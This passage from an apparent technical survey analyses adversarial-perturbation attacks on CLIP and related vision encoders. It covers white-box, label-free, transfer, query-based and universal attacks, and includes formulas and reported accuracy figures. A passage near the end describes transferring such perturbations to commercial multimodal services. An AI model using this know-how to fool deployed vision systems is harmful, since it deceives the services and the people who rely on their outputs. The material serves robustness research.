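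TTC, ATAC and BaP also contain a detector, because correcting every image would damage the clean ones. ATAC's consistency score separates clean images from those attacked with ordinary PGD almost perfectly, but detecting an attack doesn't guarantee that the label can be recovered. Recovery depends on what the attack reveals about the true class.

TTC's detector is weaker. *FPT-Noise* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that it separates clean and attacked images poorly, especially when the classes are closely related. Xing and colleagues' own results support this. When they raised the threshold from 0.2 to 0.4, so that more images received the counterattack, average accuracy under attack rose from 39.17% to 44.52%, but clean accuracy fell from 59.75% to 47.75%.

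Deng and colleagues instead compare how far the embedding moves under noise of 4/255 and of 32/255, and flag images with a large difference. They combine this test with a modified counterattack and averaging over altered views, which raises average accuracy under AutoAttack at 1/255 from 0.07% to 56.86%. But AutoAttack is a standard attack, and an attacker who knew about the noise test could design an attack to evade it.

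If attacks are rare, most of the images flagged by even a good detector will be clean. Suppose one image in 1,000 is attacked, and a detector catches 95% of attacks while wrongly flagging 5% of clean images. About 98% of the flagged images are then clean. Rejecting every flagged image would lose 5% of the clean images, whereas applying a correction that usually preserves a clean image's label would lose far fewer.

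## Zero-shot, linear-probe and fine-tuned classifiers on the same encoder

Someone who has labelled images can do without class prompts and train a classifier on top of CLIP's image encoder. This changes what an attacker has to know, and it may change how large a perturbation the attacker needs. Three classifiers are common:

- A zero-shot classifier compares the image embedding with fixed text vectors, one for each class.
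- A linear probe is a single linear layer that learns a weight vector aₖ and a bias bₖ for each class from labelled images, while the encoder stays frozen.
- A fine-tuned classifier also learns a linear layer, but training updates the encoder's weights too, which turns the encoder φ into a new function φ′.

### The three margins

For a trained classifier, the margin is the true class's lead in logits instead of in cosine similarity. With y for the true class, j for the closest wrong one and u for the normalised embedding, the margins and their slopes with respect to the pixels are

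| Classifier | Margin | Slopes |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | (t̂_y − t̂_j)·u(x) | Jᵀ(w − m·u) / ‖φ(x)‖ |
| Linear probe | (a_y − a_j)·φ(x) + b_y − b_j | Jᵀ(a_y − a_j) |
| Fine-tuned | (a′_y − a′_j)·φ′(x) + b′_y − b′_j | J′ᵀ(a′_y − a′_j) |

The linear probe replaces the text vectors with trained ones and adds biases. Unless the user normalises the embedding first, its length also affects the class scores. J, the table of how fast the embedding changes with each pixel value, is the same as for the zero-shot classifier and changes only with fine-tuning.

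### Whether trained weights resist small attacks

A trained layer can produce much larger margins than CLIP's cosines, so it might seem harder to attack. But logits have no fixed scale. Multiplying every weight and bias by ten makes the margin ten times larger without changing a single label, and it multiplies the slopes by ten as well. The budget at which the margin reaches zero is roughly

ε ≈ margin / sum of absolute slopes

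A perturbation budget of 1/255 is just enough to erase the dog photograph's zero-shot margin of 0.03 if the margin's slopes sum to 7.65. The same budget erases a probe's margin of 6, which is 200 times as large, if its slopes sum to 1,530.

Training could still improve robustness by finding a direction in which the classes are further apart relative to how far an attack moves the embedding. It could also reduce it by giving more weight to faint patterns in the images. The formula doesn't determine which effect is larger.

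The closest thing to a matched test comes from a different task, judging how similar images look. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) tests CLIP's ViT-B/32 on this task in three ways. The unmodified encoder scores 85.1 on clean images, and 0.0 and 0.1 under two attacks. Adding a small trained network raises the clean score to 89.5, but the score is 0.0 under both attacks. Updating the encoder with LoRA, a method that adds small trainable corrections to some of a model's weight matrices, gives 94.8 on clean images but only 0.5 and 0.9 under attack.

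These results suggest that training a layer is not enough to resist an attack. They can't rule out a benefit at perturbation budgets small enough that the unmodified encoder still gets some answers right, and they don't involve class labels.

Few studies compare all three classifiers on the same CLIP encoder with the same dataset, attack and perturbation budget. Comparing a zero-shot result from one paper with a fine-tuned result from another would confound the effect of the classifier with differences in the attack and in the encoder's training data and patch size.

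### A shift that fools one classifier but not the other

Even if the encoder is the weak point, the classifiers built on it need not all fail on the same attacked images. For example, suppose that an embedding has two entries, p and q, and that the prompt vectors are (0.6, 0.8) for "dog" and (0.8, 0.6) for "cat". The zero-shot classifier predicts "dog" whenever q is greater than p. Suppose also that a linear probe on the same embedding has learned to predict "dog" whenever p + q is greater than 1.7.

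| Embedding (p, q) | Distance moved | Zero-shot margin | Zero-shot answer | Probe margin | Probe answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean (0.90, 1.00) | 0 | 0.015 | Dog | 0.2 | Dog |
| Shift A (1.00, 0.90) | 0.14 | −0.015 | Cat | 0.2 | Dog |
| Shift B (0.75, 0.85) | 0.21 | 0.018 | Dog | −0.1 | Cat |
| Shift C (0.85, 0.75) | 0.25 | −0.018 | Cat | −0.1 | Cat |

Shift A runs parallel to the probe's boundary, so the probe's margin stays the same. Shift B mostly shortens the embedding, which has little effect on cosines but lowers the probe's score for "dog". Fooling both classifiers requires moving the embedding by at least 0.16, compared with 0.07 for the zero-shot classifier alone and 0.14 for the probe alone.

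Real boundaries are unlikely to be at right angles like these, because both classifiers have to separate the same classes. The more closely the trained direction a_y − a_j lines up with w, the more often one shift will cross both boundaries. Fine-tuning also changes the shift itself, because the same perturbation δ moves the embedding by about J·δ in the original encoder and about J′·δ in the fine-tuned one.

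### Attacks tailored to one classifier

An attacker who knows the whole classifier can follow the gradient of its margin. For a linear probe, this requires the probe's trained weights, which the owner may never publish. The label-free attack doesn't require them because it uses only the encoder.

In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches on a frozen DINOv2 encoder. They trained one head (the part that turns the encoder's output into an answer) to classify images and another to label every pixel (segmentation). The attacks typically changed each pixel value by about 2.5 steps.

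| Attack built on | Classification accuracy | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 96.3% | 81.4 |
| The classification head | 0.0% | 19.8 |
| The segmentation head | 40.6% | 9.2 |
| The encoder's output for the whole image | 7.9% | 19.2 |
| The encoder's outputs for each patch | 0.1% | 11.6 |

Each tailored attack does best on its own task. The attack on the patch outputs nearly matches both without using either head. The classification head, a trained layer on a frozen encoder, offers no protection at this budget.

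Pulfer and colleagues also attacked CLIP's encoder without using the prompts. CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNetV2, a newer test set for ImageNet's classes, fell from 55.95% to 0.03%. The true class was among CLIP's five highest-scoring classes for only 0.21% of the attacked images. The attack worked even after they saved the images as ordinary image files, which rounded them to 8 bits, and reloaded them for testing.

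### Attacks made without knowing the classifier

Inkawhich, McDonald and Luley (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Foundational Vision Models*, assume that the attacker can guess which public encoder a system uses but knows neither its classes nor its training images. Their attack is

minimise cos(h(x+δ), h(x)) over δ, with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here h is the image encoder's output before the last linear map into the space that images share with texts. Some linear probes also read this output. With a budget of 16/255 and 20 steps, the attack left OpenAI's zero-shot classifiers with these accuracies:

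| Encoder | Pets | Food | 20 ImageNet classes | 100 ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 1.7% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | 1.2% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| ViT-L/14 | 7.0% | 0.2% | 8.2% | 3.3% |

In every case, at least 91.8% of the answers are wrong, counting images that CLIP misclassified before the attack. The perturbation budget is 16/255, four times the usual 4/255.

Inkawhich and colleagues mainly aimed to make ordinary images look unfamiliar, so that a system that rejects pictures outside its known classes would reject them. For ViT-L/14 on the pet photographs, 93.5% of the attacked images scored below the rejection threshold, compared with 5% of clean images.

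They also compared two classifiers on the same frozen encoder, a linear probe and k-nearest neighbours, which gives an image the most common label among the training images with the closest embeddings. For DINOv2 and SWAG (a model trained on images with hashtags), they report ten pairs of accuracies on attacked pet photographs. The two classifiers differed by at most 2.9 points within a pair, although accuracy ranged from 2.5% to 71.7% depending on which models the attacker had used to build the perturbation. For a linear probe on CLIP itself, they show the effect on confidence but give no accuracy.

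Their plots of CLIP's embeddings suggest a reason. At 4/255, the attacked images were still mixed in with the clean ones. At 8/255, when the attacker had the right encoder, they had moved away into what looked like a single cluster. Once pictures of different classes lie close together, no classifier on that encoder can easily tell them apart. (Such plots squeeze many dimensions into two, so they are only a rough guide to distances.)

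An attacker can use the same kind of attack when the owner has tuned the prompts on labelled images, which changes the text vectors but not the image encoder. *Adversarial Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (2023) assumes that the attacker has both encoders but doesn't know about the tuned prompts.

### Disturbing every layer

A classifier usually needs only the encoder's final output, but other systems built on CLIP also use its intermediate layers. Hu, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *As Firm As Their Foundations*, therefore attack all of them with a method called Patch Representation Misalignment (PRM). Write f for the vector that layer l produces for patch p of the clean image and f′ for the corresponding vector of the attacked image. The attack is

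minimise Σₗ Σₚ cos(f, f′) over δ, with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255

In a Vision Transformer, the sum includes the vector for the whole image. The attack runs for 250 steps and randomly resizes the image as it goes, so that the perturbation works at several sizes.

Hu and colleagues tested PRM on more than 20 systems that segment images, detect objects, write captions or answer questions, but not on zero-shot classifiers or linear probes. They report each system's usual performance score, not a success rate. Two of the segmentation systems, SAN and DeOP, use a ViT-B/16 encoder, which allows a comparison with tailored attacks at the same budget:

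| Attack built on | SAN's score | DeOP's score |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 54.07 | 48.65 |
| SAN | 7.12 | 37.21 |
| DeOP | 35.00 | 4.57 |
| CLIP's ViT-B/16 encoder, with PRM | 6.13 | 5.69 |

SAN and DeOP evidently share a weakness, because PRM breaks both. But the attack tailored to SAN leaves DeOP with about three quarters of its score, and the attack tailored to DeOP leaves SAN with about two thirds. So a common encoder makes it possible to fool both systems with one perturbation, but attacking one system doesn't automatically produce such a perturbation. PRM even did slightly better against SAN than the attack that used SAN's own loss. PRM attacked an encoder trained on LAION, a public image collection, so that encoder's weights may differ from those in SAN and DeOP.

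Systems that answer questions about images kept more of their normal accuracy under PRM, 67% on average. Hu and colleagues suggest that these systems can often guess the answer from the wording of the question. The strongest attack left object detectors with 29% of their normal score on classes they had trained on and 14% on new classes. This difference may arise because detectors have to rely more on CLIP's original features for new classes, but their scores on those classes were also lower before the attack.

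### What happens when the owner fine-tunes the encoder

Inkawhich and colleagues make the important assumption that the owner leaves the encoder unchanged. Pulfer and colleagues built perturbations on three published encoders and tested them on fine-tuned versions of those encoders. All three published encoders learned from images without labels or captions, and none is a CLIP model. The table gives accuracy on ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes under the encoder-only attack.

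| Encoder | Unchanged, with a trained layer | Fine-tuned with LoRA | All weights fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.2% | 10.4% | 92.4% |
| MAE | 6.2% | 15.6% | 87.3% |
| MSN | 9.9% | 14.0% | 84.5% |

Attacks tailored to the original classifiers similarly left accuracy at 5% to 6% after LoRA and 76% to 92% after full fine-tuning. LoRA changes the encoder too little to stop the old perturbations. Full fine-tuning stops most of them, but the high figures in the last column don't measure robust accuracy because the attacker used the old weights. An attacker with the new weights could compute new gradients and use them to make new perturbations.

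Results are less consistent for systems derived from CLIP. *Bridging the Task Gap* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) studied DenseCLIP, an object detector that starts from a CLIP ResNet-50 and fine-tunes it. PGD on the original CLIP at 8/255 cut the share of image-caption matches it got right from 46.24% to 0.1%, but the same perturbations lowered DenseCLIP's detection score only from 24.0 to 20.3. PGD on DenseCLIP reduced its own score to 0.0 but left the original CLIP at 42.08%. DenseCLIP also has extra components and performs a different task, so fine-tuning may not be the only reason the perturbations transferred poorly.

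A test by Hu and colleagues suggests the opposite. They built PRM attacks on a large convolutional CLIP encoder and on a version of it fine-tuned on ImageNet, then applied both sets to seven segmentation models that use CLIP encoders. The fine-tuned encoder produced the stronger attack on four models and the weaker one on three. One model's score fell from 49.57 without an attack to 5.65 under the attack from the original encoder and 5.14 under the attack from the fine-tuned one. An attack from an encoder of the same design trained only on ImageNet labels lowered the score to 29.32.

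This fine-tuned encoder therefore kept much of the weakness it shared with other CLIP models. PRM's perturbations may have carried over so well because PRM disturbs every layer and runs for 250 steps, compared with 10 for PGD in the DenseCLIP test. How much the fine-tuning changed the weights probably matters too. The results for DINOv2, MAE and MSN are therefore a poor basis for assuming that full fine-tuning would protect a CLIP classifier from attacks on the published encoder.

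### Why clean accuracy can rise by itself

Ordinary fine-tuning increases the margin on clean images but doesn't limit its slopes with respect to the pixels. Suppose fine-tuning raises an image's margin from −1 to 2 logits, so the classifier now gets the image right. If an attack at 1/255 can lower the margin by 3, the classifier still gets it wrong under attack, and fine-tuning has improved only clean accuracy. Fine-tuning can also make the slopes steeper if the classifier comes to rely more on faint patterns.

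The LoRA results on image similarity fit this account, as does a comparison in *Battle of the Backbones* (Goldblum, Souri and colleagues, 2023), which measured ImageNet accuracy under 20 steps of PGD. A ViT-B trained on the labels of the much larger ImageNet-21k was more accurate on clean images than one trained only on ImageNet (84.53% against 79.15%), but less accurate under attack with a perturbation size of 1/255 (23.04% against 27.08%).

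But fine-tuning on clean images doesn't always leave a model defenceless. Goldblum and colleagues also tested a CLIP ViT-B trained on LAION-2B, which has about two billion image-caption pairs, and then fine-tuned on ImageNet, apparently with all its weights updated. It scored 85.19% on clean images, 47.91% at 1/255 and 28.35% at 2/255. They give no results for the same encoder as a zero-shot classifier or with a linear probe, so we don't know how much fine-tuning contributed. PGD with 20 steps is also a fairly weak test, especially if the trained layer produces large logits, so AutoAttack might lower these figures considerably.

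Some evidence suggests that part of this robustness is real. Xing and colleagues found that fine-tuning on clean Tiny-ImageNet images made CLIP's encoder somewhat less sensitive to small pixel changes, while adversarial fine-tuning reduced its sensitivity by orders of magnitude.

### Robust encoders with a trained layer

An encoder that barely moves under attack should protect any linear probe built on it, because the probe's margin can change by at most

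‖a_y − a_j‖ · ‖φ(x+δ) − φ(x)‖

If adversarial fine-tuning has kept the second factor small for every permitted perturbation, the probe needs only a moderate margin on the clean image to keep its label. Training the probe then doesn't require attacked images.

The study of image similarity supports this for a small trained network, which is more flexible than a linear layer. The table compares an ordinary CLIP encoder with an adversarially fine-tuned one, both using the convolutional ConvNeXt-B design.

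| Encoder | Added network | Clean score | First attack | Second attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 87.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary | Small trained network | 90.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Robust | None | 90.6 | 74.3 | 66.1 |
| Robust | Small trained network | 92.5 | 78.2 | 69.0 |

The trained network improves the clean score with both encoders, but it improves the scores under attack only with the robust encoder.

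The bound does not guarantee this if the owner then fine-tunes the robust encoder on clean images, because training replaces φ with φ′ and can make the slopes steep again. Researchers could measure how much protection remains by building all three classifiers for the same dataset on one of the encoders from Schlarmann and colleagues, then attacking each classifier with its own gradients at 2/255. Applying a single set of encoder-only perturbations to all three would show how often they fail on the same images.

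## Attacks made on one model and used on another

In a transfer attack, the attacker builds the perturbation on one model, the surrogate, and then submits the perturbed image to the model they want to fool, the victim. If the attacker can query the victim, they can also use the surrogate to guide a trial-and-error search.

### Why success on the surrogate may not carry over

Write gᵢ for the slope of the surrogate's margin at pixel value i, and vᵢ for the slope of the victim's margin there. The best small attack on the surrogate moves every value by ε against the sign of gᵢ. To first order, this changes the victim's margin by

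−ε · Σᵢ sign(gᵢ)·vᵢ

The attack's change to a pixel value lowers the victim's margin if the two models' slopes for that value have the same sign, and raises it if they have opposite signs. If the victim's slopes are all the same size and the signs agree for a fraction *a* of the pixel values, the victim's margin falls by 2*a* − 1 times as much as it would under a white-box attack. The table assumes a photograph on which a white-box attack needs a perturbation of 1/255.

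| Signs that agree | Share of the white-box effect | Budget needed on the victim |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1/255 |
| 75% | 50% | 2/255 |
| 60% | 20% | 5/255 |
| 55% | 10% | 10/255 |
| 50% | 0% | No budget is enough |

The attack works equally well on the surrogate in all five rows, so success on the surrogate does not predict success on the victim. The estimate is too crude for large perturbations, but it explains why transfer attacks need larger budgets. Most of the studies below use budgets between 8/255 and 16/255. At 16/255, a pixel value of 120 can become anything from 104 to 136, so these results are not comparable with white-box results at 1/255.

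Inkawhich and colleagues varied the perturbation budget on pet photographs, using two CLIP models as surrogates. An attack with a budget of about 8/255 often did as much damage to one of the surrogates as the transferred attack did to other CLIP models at 16/255. Random noise at 16/255 had very little effect.

Attacks were already known to transfer only partly between supervised classifiers. In *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (2021), attacks built on a large ResNet made a Vision Transformer misclassify 11.8% of ImageNet pictures, and attacks in the other direction succeeded 34.3% of the time. The share of matching signs is the same in both directions, so the asymmetry must have another cause, such as smaller margins in one model. Attacks usually transferred between models of the same family.

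### Making a perturbation carry over

The label-free attack by Inkawhich and colleagues targets the embedding instead of one set of class scores, but it isn't clear that this improves transfer. *Mutual-modality Adversarial Attack with Semantic Perturbation* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2024) used CLIP as the surrogate and combined three losses: an embedding loss that moved the embedding away from its clean position, a loss that pulled it towards an unrelated class prompt, and a loss that raised the classification loss. The ImageNet accuracy of a supervised ResNet-50 fell from 76.5% to 54.3% with all three losses and to 54.7% without the embedding loss, so the embedding loss added almost nothing.

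Changing the prompts helped the attack much more. After each round, Ye and colleagues rewrote the prompt template so that CLIP recovered the right answers, then attacked again with the new prompts. This lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy to 25.3%, compared with 39.7% for random prompt changes, which didn't help at all on CIFAR-10.

Another approach is to average the loss over several surrogates:

minimise (1/k) Σᵢ Lᵢ(x+δ) over δ, with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

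An attack that averages over several surrogate models favours directions that lower the margin in several of them, because a direction that works on only one contributes little to the average. Inkawhich and colleagues attacked ConvNeXt-XXL, a very large convolutional CLIP model, on the pet photographs at 16/255. Its accuracy was 26.8% with one CLIP surrogate, 19.7% with two, and 7.7% when they added DINOv2, which was trained without captions. *X-Transfer Attacks* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) averages over many CLIP encoders to build a universal perturbation.

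Averaging over models can fail when one dominates. Liu and colleagues attacked the original CLIP and the DenseCLIP object detector with one perturbation of 8/255. The two models' gradients often pointed in different directions, and the detector's tended to dominate. Attacking both losses together reduced the detection score to 0.0 but only lowered the share of image-caption matches CLIP got right from 46.24% to 39.1%. Using 6/255 on the detector and then 2/255 on CLIP left a detection score of 5.1 and 0.24% of CLIP's matches correct. The attack used both models' gradients, so the result shows how to combine surrogates but doesn't test transfer to an unseen model.

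The attacker can also vary the input. Before computing the gradient at each step, Inkawhich and colleagues resized the image with probability one half to a width between 170 and 224 pixels. Patterns that work only when they line up exactly with the surrogate's patches tend to cancel out over many steps. Momentum has a similar smoothing effect.

### Middle layers and trained generators

The last layers of a classifier are specific to its training task, while the middle layers have more in common across models. The PRM attack by Hu and colleagues therefore disturbs every layer of CLIP's encoder. Attackers can also train a generator, a network that produces a perturbation for an image in a single pass. Training takes hours, but the generator can then perturb new images without a separate search for each one.

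Yang, Jeong and Yoon (2024), in *Prompt-Driven Contrastive Learning for Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, combine the two ideas. Their generator learns to change a middle layer of VGG-16, a supervised convolutional network. It also learns from CLIP's ViT-B/16 through a second loss:

‖u′ − t̂_far‖² + max(0, 1 − ‖u′ − t̂_y‖)²

Here u′ is the normalised embedding of the attacked image, t̂_y is the prompt for the true class, and t̂_far is the least similar of 16 randomly chosen class prompts. The first term pulls u′ towards t̂_far, and the second is meant to push it away from t̂_y but is zero when u′ and t̂_y are more than 1 apart. At a typical CLIP similarity of 0.28 they are already 1.2 apart, so the first term probably accounts for nearly all of the attack's effect.

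At 10/255, the generator lowers the average accuracy of eight supervised ImageNet classifiers from 75.63% to 38.60%. An earlier generator that uses only the middle-layer loss lowers it to 42.93%, so most of the effect doesn't depend on CLIP. Changing the perturbation budget makes a larger difference than changing the generator. With the new generator, average accuracy is 60.41% at 6/255 and 48.84% at 8/255. The effect also varies by architecture, since a ResNet-50 falls to 20.87% but a supervised ViT-B/16 still scores 65.53%, although the generator was trained partly with a CLIP model of the same design.

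Yang and colleagues also compared their generator with four attacks that vary the input or mix it with other images. The surrogate was VGG-16 and the victim was Inception-v3, another convolutional network. The generator caused Inception-v3 to misclassify 54.78% of the images it had originally classified correctly, compared with 28.08% to 37.44% for the other four attacks.

Their evidence on zero-shot CLIP is much more limited. They show attacked images that CLIP mislabels, but don't report its accuracy. CLIP's encoders helped to train the generator, so these images also don't show that the attack works on a CLIP model the attacker has never used.

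### Which CLIP models share their weaknesses

Inkawhich and colleagues test attacks from six surrogates on eight zero-shot victims. Of the eight victims, three are OpenAI's and five are open CLIP models trained on LAION's public image collections, including two convolutional ones (ConvNeXt). The table shows accuracy on Food101 at 16/255, with surrogates in rows and victims in columns. The zero and near-zero values on the diagonal are white-box results.

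| Surrogate | OpenAI B/32 | OpenAI B/16 | OpenAI L/14 | LAION B/32 | LAION L/14 | LAION H/14 | ConvNeXt-L | ConvNeXt-XXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 80.1% | 86.1% | 91.3% | 80.9% | 90.1% | 91.9% | 89.7% | 92.3% |
| OpenAI B/32 | 0.0% | 6.7% | 18.4% | 2.9% | 18.1% | 24.0% | 24.5% | 30.2% |
| OpenAI B/16 | 11.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% | 14.2% | 10.6% | 14.9% | 15.4% | 18.9% |
| OpenAI L/14 | 26.3% | 9.0% | 0.2% | 27.5% | 13.4% | 15.4% | 22.8% | 23.6% |
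| LAION B/32 | 1.3% | 5.0% | 17.4% | 0.0% | 11.4% | 16.3% | 18.8% | 25.2% |
| LAION L/14 | 11.2% | 3.9% | 3.8% | ~8.6% | 0.0% | 2.6% | 9.5% | 10.8% |
| LAION H/14 | 9.6% | 2.6% | 1.4% | 8.7% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 7.4% | 7.1% |

(The value marked ~ is calculated from the row's average.)

Attacks built on the B/32 models transfer better to a model with the same architecture than to one with the same training data. An attack built on OpenAI's B/32 leaves LAION's B/32 with 2.9% accuracy, but leaves OpenAI's L/14 with 18.4%. Attacks built on LAION's B/32 also fool OpenAI's B/32 more often than they fool LAION's L/14. The gap is wider on a set of 20 ImageNet classes, where an attack built on LAION's B/32 leaves OpenAI's B/32 with 18.2% accuracy and LAION's L/14 with 52.1%.

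Shared training data seems to have a small effect when the architectures are held fixed. On the 20 ImageNet classes, an attack made on a B/32 model lowers an L/14 victim's accuracy by 3 to 6 points more if the two models were trained on data from the same source than if they weren't. Changing the victim's architecture can change its accuracy under attack by more than 30 points.

Patch size may explain much of the architecture effect. OpenAI's B/16 has the same number of layers as its B/32, but its 16-pixel patches are closer in width to the L/14's 14-pixel patches than to the B/32's 32-pixel ones. Attacks built on the B/16 do more damage to the L/14 than to the B/32 on Food101, on the pet photographs and on the 20 ImageNet classes. A model's first layer turns each patch into a vector, so patterns fitted to one patch size may work better on models with similar patch sizes. The L/14 is also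 a larger model, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of patch size.

The ConvNeXt models don't use the Vision Transformer design, and they are usually harder to fool with attacks made on these surrogates. On the pet photographs, an attack made on LAION's B/32 lowers ConvNeXt-XXL's accuracy from 94.1% on clean images to 64.5%. But an attack made on LAION's H/14 lowers it to 26.8%, so a different architecture offers only partial protection. The eight models include neither OpenAI's ResNets nor SigLIP, whose training loss differs from CLIP's.

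A surrogate's training data seems to affect how well its attacks transfer. On the pet photographs, the average accuracy of the other seven models is 57.6% under attacks made on OpenAI's L/14 and 19.4% under attacks made on LAION's L/14. LAION's L/14 is the better surrogate even against OpenAI's B/16, whose accuracy falls to 10.7%, compared with 42.6% under attacks made on OpenAI's L/14. Choosing a surrogate whose attacks transfer well in general therefore matters more than matching the victim's training data.

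Inkawhich and colleagues suspect that LAION's H/14 is the best single surrogate because of its size. Size can't be the whole explanation, because L/14, the largest OpenAI model in the comparison, is the worst of the three OpenAI surrogates on all four datasets. The attack may not have run long enough on L/14. On the pet photographs, the white-box attack left L/14 with 7.0% accuracy, and the attack transferred from H/14 left it with 7.2%. Stronger attacks reduce L/14's accuracy to zero at 2/255, so the two results are close because the white-box attack was weak.

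### Between CLIP and supervised classifiers

Surrogates outside the CLIP family work less well. Ye and colleagues transferred attacks between CLIP and a supervised ResNet-50 in both directions. On ImageNet, an attack made on the ResNet-50 lowered CLIP's accuracy from 59.0% to 41.9%, and their basic attack made on CLIP lowered the ResNet-50's from 76.5% to 54.3%. Each model kept 71% of its clean accuracy. CLIP was therefore no better as a surrogate than the ResNet-50 until Ye and colleagues added the changing prompts.

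*Foundation Model-oriented Robustness* (2023) reports that CLIP is strongly resilient to attacks made on other models, but the evidence is indirect. The paper uses CLIP to decide which altered images still show the right object, and finds that starting from FGSM images barely changes the robustness score it reports. FGSM is a single-step attack, so this result doesn't show whether CLIP would resist the longer attacks above.

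Targeted attacks are harder to transfer because the victim model has to choose one particular wrong label. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021) uses surrogates with a small amount of adversarial training, which probably makes them rely less on patterns that other models ignore. At 16/255, perturbations made on one such ResNet-50 caused another convolutional network, DenseNet-121, to output the chosen label on 78.8% of images, but the rate was only 2.4% for zero-shot CLIP with ViT-B/32. The paper reports that slight robustness in the surrogate still improved targeted transfer to CLIP substantially.

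Attacks made on surrogate CLIP models can transfer much better when the image doesn't have to show a recognizable object. Inkawhich and colleagues started from random noise and used two LAION models to increase its similarity to a target class. OpenAI's L/14 then classified 77.8% of the images as the target class when the options were pet breeds, and 94.0% when they were the 20 ImageNet classes. These rates don't apply to photographs, where the attack also has to overcome the object already in the picture.

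### Searching by query

What an attacker can learn from a query depends on what the victim returns. Suppose a zero-shot classifier returns its class probabilities. The attacker can then calculate the margin from the two highest ones:

m = ln(p_y / p_j) / s

In the dog example, the margin is ln(0.95/0.05)/100, or about 0.03. Even without knowing the scale factor s, the attacker can see whether a small change to the image raised or lowered the margin. Measuring the slope for every pixel value separately would take about 150,000 queries, so score-based attacks such as Square Attack (up to 5,000 queries) change many values at once. Many CLIP studies run only the APGD parts of AutoAttack. These tests leave out Square Attack, so they don't show how well CLIP resists score-based attacks.

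If the classifier returns only the top label, most small changes have no visible effect. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*, search for a direction in which the label changes after the shortest possible distance:

1. Pick a direction and find the distance at which the label changes, by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it.
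2. Tilt the direction slightly at random and query the image at the old distance. If the label is still correct, the boundary is now further away. If it is wrong, the boundary is closer.
3. Combine the results of many random tilts into an estimate of the best way to turn, then turn and repeat.

Each tilt takes only one query but reveals only a sign. With q random tilts and d pixel values, the expected cosine similarity between the estimate and the true gradient is about

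√(2q / πd)

For 100 tilts and 150,528 values, the expected cosine similarity with the true gradient is 0.02. A surrogate can help because its gradient is often a better guess than a random direction. If the surrogate's gradient has a cosine similarity of 0.1 with the true one, adding it as one more tilt of equal weight raises the expected similarity only to 0.03. Giving each direction its ideal weight would raise it to about 0.10. Ma and colleagues' Prior-OPT approximates this weighting, while their simpler Prior-Sign-OPT uses equal weights.

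The table shows their success rates against a supervised Vision Transformer on ImageNet, with ConViT, another transformer-based model, as the surrogate. An attack counts as successful if the square root of the sum of squared changes to the pixel values is below 12.27. A change of that size spread evenly over the image would alter each pixel value by about 8/255, but individual values may change by more.

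| Label-only attack | 1,000 queries | 2,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior-Sign-OPT | 8.4% | 23.8% | 83.6% | 98.1% |
| Prior-OPT | 26.2% | 65.7% | 94.7% | 99.2% |
| Prior-OPT, starting from a PGD attack on the surrogate | 83.6% | 89.7% | 96.3% | 98.9% |

A good starting point saves thousands of queries, but after 10,000 queries it makes no difference to the success rate. The perturbations keep shrinking after the label has changed. With Prior-OPT, the average perturbation size after 10,000 queries would be about 2.5/255 per value if spread evenly.

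An attack can do worse with a poorly matched surrogate than with no surrogate. On the same victim, Prior-OPT with a ResNet-50 surrogate ends with perturbations equivalent to 3.4/255, compared with 3.0/255 for Sign-OPT, the version without a surrogate. Surrogate gradients also can't replace the random tilts. On another transformer-based victim, versions that used only surrogate gradients did no better than Sign-OPT beyond 2,000 queries.

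Ma and colleagues also ran label-only attacks on zero-shot CLIP ViT-L/14, using 1,000 images. The query counts above come from a supervised model and may differ for CLIP, which has different margins and class boundaries.

### Hidden copies and deployed services

All the victim models in the CLIP comparison are public, but Inkawhich and colleagues chose not to use the models' gradients. They argue that attackers can often guess the victim model, or include several popular models as surrogates, because a few models account for most downloads. In June 2023, OpenAI's ViT-L/14 was the most downloaded zero-shot image classifier on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

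A deployed service may add obstacles that these tests leave out, such as resizing or compressing the image, limiting the number of queries, or blocking an account that submits thousands of nearly identical pictures. Yang and colleagues measured the effect of compression on a supervised Inception-v3. Their perturbations at 10/255 reduced its accuracy to 32.99% without compression and to 57.92% when they applied JPEG compression at a setting of 75% before classification. Accuracy on compressed clean images was 74.68%, so the attack still worked on some images.

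*Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) builds perturbations on CLIP's ViT-L/14 and uses them against other models, including the commercial services GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. In one task, each system has to name the category of a CIFAR-10 image. These systems answer in generated text instead of comparing an image embedding with class prompts, so their error rates can't be used as estimates for a deployed CLIP classifier.

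The same study also attacks open models. Two of them, LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, use the surrogate itself, CLIP's ViT-L/14, as their image encoder, so the attacker has that encoder's gradients. Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 and Kimi-VL use other encoders and are a better test of transfer. A test of a deployed zero-shot classifier would need a service that scores images against written labels, with its own resizing and compression left in place.

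## One perturbation for every image

In a transfer attack, the attacker reuses a perturbation on a new model but still computes a separate one for each image. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that causes errors on many images, including ones the attacker didn't use to compute it.

### An average over images

An ordinary untargeted attack gives each image xᵢ its own perturbation δᵢ. A universal attack looks for one δ that works for all n images:

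per image: maximise L(xᵢ+δᵢ, yᵢ) over δᵢ, separately for each i

universal: maximise (1/n) Σᵢ L(xᵢ+δ, yᵢ) over δ

Universal and per-image perturbations both keep every pixel change within ε. The best universal perturbation cannot raise the average loss more than the best per-image perturbations do, because the universal perturbation is also an allowed choice for each image.

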